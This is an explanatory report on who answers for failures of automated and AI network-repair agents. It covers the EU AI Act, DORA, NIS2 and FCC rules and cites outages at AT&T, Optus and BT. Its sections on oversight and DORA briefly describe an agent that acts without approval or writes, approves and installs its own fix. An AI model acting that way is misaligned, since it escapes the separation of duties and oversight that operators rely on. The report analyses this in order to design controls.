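The telecom outages support Elish less clearly. An AT&T employee connected the equipment that set off the 2024 outage, but the FCC mainly faulted the company's missing reviews and controls. Optus's chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, publicly resigned 12 days after the company's 2023 outage. Engineers may still have taken the blame inside these companies, which seldom publish disciplinary decisions.

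### Contracts and named managers

Contracts can move responsibility back to whoever controlled the cause. An operator can require its vendor to give notice of any model change, hand over the logs after an incident, allow outside tests and pay for defined failures. The vendor needs matching terms with the model provider, because it can only report changes it has been told about. The operator can also set out in writing how long an engineer's review should take, what evidence the screen must show, and that nobody will be disciplined for stopping the software in good faith.

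Regulators can also hold individual managers responsible. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, banks must assign responsibilities to named managers, who can face penalties if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. When TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to supervise the supplier's preparations properly.

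The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models divides responsibility more finely. It applies only to providers of the most capable models and covers risks of very large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), such a provider must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

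A telecom operator could use the same division of responsibility, although the code doesn't determine who is responsible for the operator's routers. For the traffic move, a board committee would provide oversight, the head of transport operations would own the risk, a risk team would monitor it, and an auditor would provide assurance. The engineer on duty would have none of these roles.

The same chapter requires providers to give these people staff, money, information and computing power. Without these resources, naming a manager only moves the blame up a level, because an executive who is responsible for a repair agent but can't see its error rate has little more control over it than the engineer does.

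### When the EU AI Act applies to network repair

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The reason, according to Recital 55 in the Act's preamble, is that a failure could endanger many lives and seriously disrupt society and the economy.

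The Act does not cover simple automation. Under the Act, an AI system must infer its outputs from the data it receives, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Judging by the published accounts, the Act would therefore probably not have covered AT&T's protect mode, the limits in Optus's routers or the AWS software that emptied a DNS record.

For an AI agent, the test is narrow. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would treat it as high-risk under point 2 only if it meets three conditions:

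- It directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, by preventing or limiting dangers that would injure people or damage property.
- Its intended use is in one of the listed sectors. Digital infrastructure includes public telecom networks, cloud services, data centres, internet exchange points and DNS services.
- Its user is an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services.

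The first condition excludes most self-healing functions. For example, moving traffic off a line card keeps video calls running but doesn't prevent a physical danger such as a fire. The draft lists network optimisation, load prediction and trouble-ticket handling as uses that are not high-risk. The table adds some of the draft's examples from other systems.

| What the AI does | High-risk in the draft? | Why |
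|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes | It protects the building and the people in it |
| Detects anomalies in a power grid to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports functions critical to the grid |
| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No | An operator decides what to do, and other safeguards exist |
| Optimises a telecom network | No | It improves the service |

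The two grid examples in the middle are hard to tell apart, since both detect trouble and inform a person. The European Commission's online list of examples excludes the warning tool partly because it "does not act on itself" and can't cause an outage by giving a false alarm. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a telecom agent that acts without approval. Anyone arguing to exclude the agent would have to claim instead that its purpose isn't physical safety.

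The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Under its preamble, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant solely for performance, efficiency or automation don't count. The vendor's description of a product therefore matters a great deal, and a vendor has an obvious reason to describe a repair agent as an efficiency tool.

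### The argument from emergency calls

The opposite reading is also plausible, because someone may die if a wrong repair blocks an emergency call. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, the Commission's guidance treats a system as a safety component if it has a safety purpose or if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever its purpose. An agent that can disconnect a mobile core seems to meet the second test, and recital 55's concern with large-scale danger to life supports that view.

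The draft's chapter on critical infrastructure makes it difficult to reach the high-risk label, because the test is whether a system directly protects physical integrity. The chapter excludes a tool that analyses road traffic even though the tool "may affect the availability of services", and a lost emergency call is also a loss of service. The best candidate for the label would be AI intended to protect emergency calls, for example by deciding when a disconnected base station should release its phones. Such AI is meant to keep people safe, but it still doesn't protect the physical network.

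Nobody can settle this question yet. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the guidance isn't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since.

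Two other provisions could bring a network agent under the high-risk rules. First, an agent could be high-risk under a product law instead of Annex III. The draft mentions radio equipment, which would include a base station, but the AI would have to be a safety component of equipment that needs an outside conformity assessment. Under the draft, connected agents also count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a vendor couldn't avoid the high-risk label by splitting a data centre's fire-protection agent into one that observes, one that plans and one that acts.

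The third condition is awkward for vendors because the same software can be high-risk at one operator and not at another. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's summary, notes that an operator needn't tell its vendor about its critical status and can instead require a compliant product in the purchase contract.

### Exchanges and payment systems

Point 2 of Annex III doesn't list finance. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive treats banking and financial market infrastructure as separate sectors from digital infrastructure, so an exchange doesn't count as "digital infrastructure" just because it runs on computers. Annex III does cover some financial uses of AI, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as examples. Those rules protect people applying for a loan or a policy, but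 an agent that moves a settlement system to its standby site makes no decisions about individual customers.

A cloud company that hosts an exchange is in a listed sector, but its repair agent would be high-risk only if it protected physical safety. In a cooling failure like the one that stopped trading at CME in 2025, the line might fall between AI that prevents a fire when equipment overheats, which could be high-risk, and AI that moves trading to another site, which wouldn't be.

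### Logs and oversight for high-risk systems

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An operator that builds its own agent is both.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risks and to monitoring its operation |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely |
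| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy, so a person who monitors the system and can stop it could be enough. Only certain biometric identification systems need confirmation by two people.

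Under the Act, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, because the bias persisted after training in the experiments. Article 26 is more useful because it requires the deployer to give its overseers training, authority and support. If the operator in the opening example used a high-risk agent and left one untrained engineer to supervise it all night, the operator would be at fault. This gives the engineer some protection against taking the blame, as in Elish's crumple zone.

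The Omnibus delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but left the core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. It isn't clear whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant design change, but the operator should review its own approval again either way.

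### Rules that apply whatever the technology

An operator whose agent falls outside the high-risk rules still has legal duties under older, broader laws that govern the service itself. These laws apply whether a person, a script or a language model caused a failure.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers telecom operators and cloud providers. Under NIS2, an event that makes a service unavailable counts as an incident even if nobody attacked the network. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms, including banks, trading venues and clearing houses, since January 2025. It doesn't cover operators of payment systems as such, so the most important euro systems follow separate central bank rules. In the US, the SEC's Regulation SCI governs the technology of exchanges and clearing agencies, and the FCC has reporting rules for telecom outages.

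| Rule | Human approval | Record | Test | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Managers approve the safeguards, not each action | No fixed format, but regulators can demand evidence | Procedures to assess whether safeguards work | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report in a month |
| DORA | Changes need approval, which can follow afterwards in an emergency | All system changes | Yearly, including the switch to standby equipment | First notice within 4 hours of classing an incident as major, and 24 hours of noticing it |
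| Regulation SCI | Not for each action | Generally kept for five years | Yearly test of backup plans with selected members | At once for significant events, and in writing within 24 hours |
| FCC outage rules | None | No general log of automated actions | No general test of automation | Within 120 minutes for large mobile outages |

DORA comes closest to requiring a human in the loop. Firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems, and the detailed rules separate the people who approve a change from those who request or carry it out. An agent that writes, approves and installs its own fix would break that separation. A playbook that managers have approved in advance may satisfy the rule. It is less certain that an agent's improvised repair counts as an emergency change, and a firm would need its financial supervisor's view before relying on that.

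Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its own compliance even when it uses an outside supplier, and its management body has ultimate responsibility for technology risk. Under NIS2, managers must approve and oversee cybersecurity safeguards, and national law must allow authorities to hold them liable for breaches.

US operators must report a mobile outage to the FCC if it lasts at least 30 minutes and affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. The overloaded route in the opening example caused a 40-minute outage for 50,000 customers, or 2 million user-minutes, so a US operator would have had to notify the FCC within two hours of discovering it. The operator needs to be able to read the record of the agent's action by then, at least well enough to describe what happened.

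Emergency-call rules are about whether calls get through. EU law requires voice providers to take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted. US mobile operators must pass on 911 calls, including those from people who aren't their customers, and Australian operators must also check on the welfare of people whose emergency calls failed. None of these duties requires approval before a repair. They may make automatic action necessary, for example when a disconnected base station has to release its phones.

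### What AT&T and Optus paid

AT&T gave affected customers a $5 credit for the February 2024 outage. The FCC's public safety bureau referred the case to the agency's enforcement bureau for possible rule violations, but no penalty for that outage appears to be public.

AT&T did settle a smaller case, over an August 2023 outage that people sometimes confuse with this one. A contractor's technician accidentally disabled part of the company's 911 network during a test, and the network didn't automatically adjust. The outage lasted 74 minutes, and more than 400 emergency calls failed. The lack of an automatic response helped explain the outage but didn't excuse it, and in 2024 AT&T agreed to pay $950,000 and follow a three-year compliance plan.

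Optus offered its customers at least 200 gigabytes of free data after the November 2023 outage. A year later it paid penalties of more than A$12 million. The Australian Communications and Media Authority found that Optus had failed to give 2,145 people access to the emergency number and to carry out 369 required welfare checks. Optus was held responsible even though its routers had followed their settings. Many of the breaches came after the routers had acted, when staff should have been phoning people.

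No regulator seems to have accepted the defence that automation was to blame in a published decision on an outage or trading failure. The SEC penalised Knight Capital for lacking controls, although a forgotten program had sent the orders. These cases are limited evidence that the defence would fail in court, because companies usually settle before a court rules on it.

A Canadian tribunal ruled on a similar question in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot had given a passenger wrong advice about a refund, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$800. It was a small consumer case with no force outside British Columbia, but the tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for everything on its website. A company that gave an agent access to its routers would find it hard to escape the same reasoning.

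Automation may still matter to the defence when a rule requires a company or manager to have taken reasonable steps, because good tests, limits and records can help to show that they did. The useful argument is that the operator controlled its software properly, which is nearly the opposite of arguing that the software acted alone.

### The UK, Australia and Singapore

Financial supervisors in all three countries focus on how long a service may be down and who is accountable, and none has a general rule that a person must approve each repair.

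UK firms must set a limit on how long each important service can be disrupted and, since March 2025, must be able to stay within it. Australia's prudential standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025, also requires firms to set tolerance levels for disruption and makes the board ultimately accountable for operational risk. A separate Australian law requires banks and insurers to name accountable executives, who can lose deferred pay or be barred from such posts.

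Singapore limits unscheduled downtime of a bank's critical systems to four hours in any 12 months, and requires the bank to notify the Monetary Authority of Singapore within an hour of discovering a serious incident. After repeated failures at DBS, the country's largest bank, the authority barred it from making non-essential technology changes for six months from November 2023. DBS cut its chief executive's variable pay for that year by 30%. Such a ban could hurt a company that depends on constant automated updates more than a fine would.

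A company can be fined for a failed recovery even when people, rather than software, are in charge of it. In 2024, the UK telecom regulator Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million after nearly 14,000 attempts to call the emergency services failed. Staff had tried to switch to the backup system by hand, but the instructions were poor and the team didn't know the procedure. Ofcom penalised the company, which had not prepared adequately, rather than the staff who made the mistake.

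### Whether operators are ready

The available figures on readiness are indirect. IoT Insider, citing a 2026 TM Forum discussion paper, reports that 43% of telecom operators are already investing in the governance, audit and assurance needed for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or company keeps under its own control. Operators could use the same logs and controls to meet safety rules, but the figure doesn't show how many are able to comply with the AI Act. TM Forum also presents sovereign AI partly as a chance for operators to sell new services.

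NGMN, which represents operators, expects large-scale use of agents to depend less on better models than on supporting systems, including secure identities for agents, auditable execution and practical ways for people to supervise them. Operators will need much of this well before December 2027, whatever the Commission decides about safety components, because the NIS2 reporting deadlines and the emergency-call rules already apply to a network that an agent repairs.
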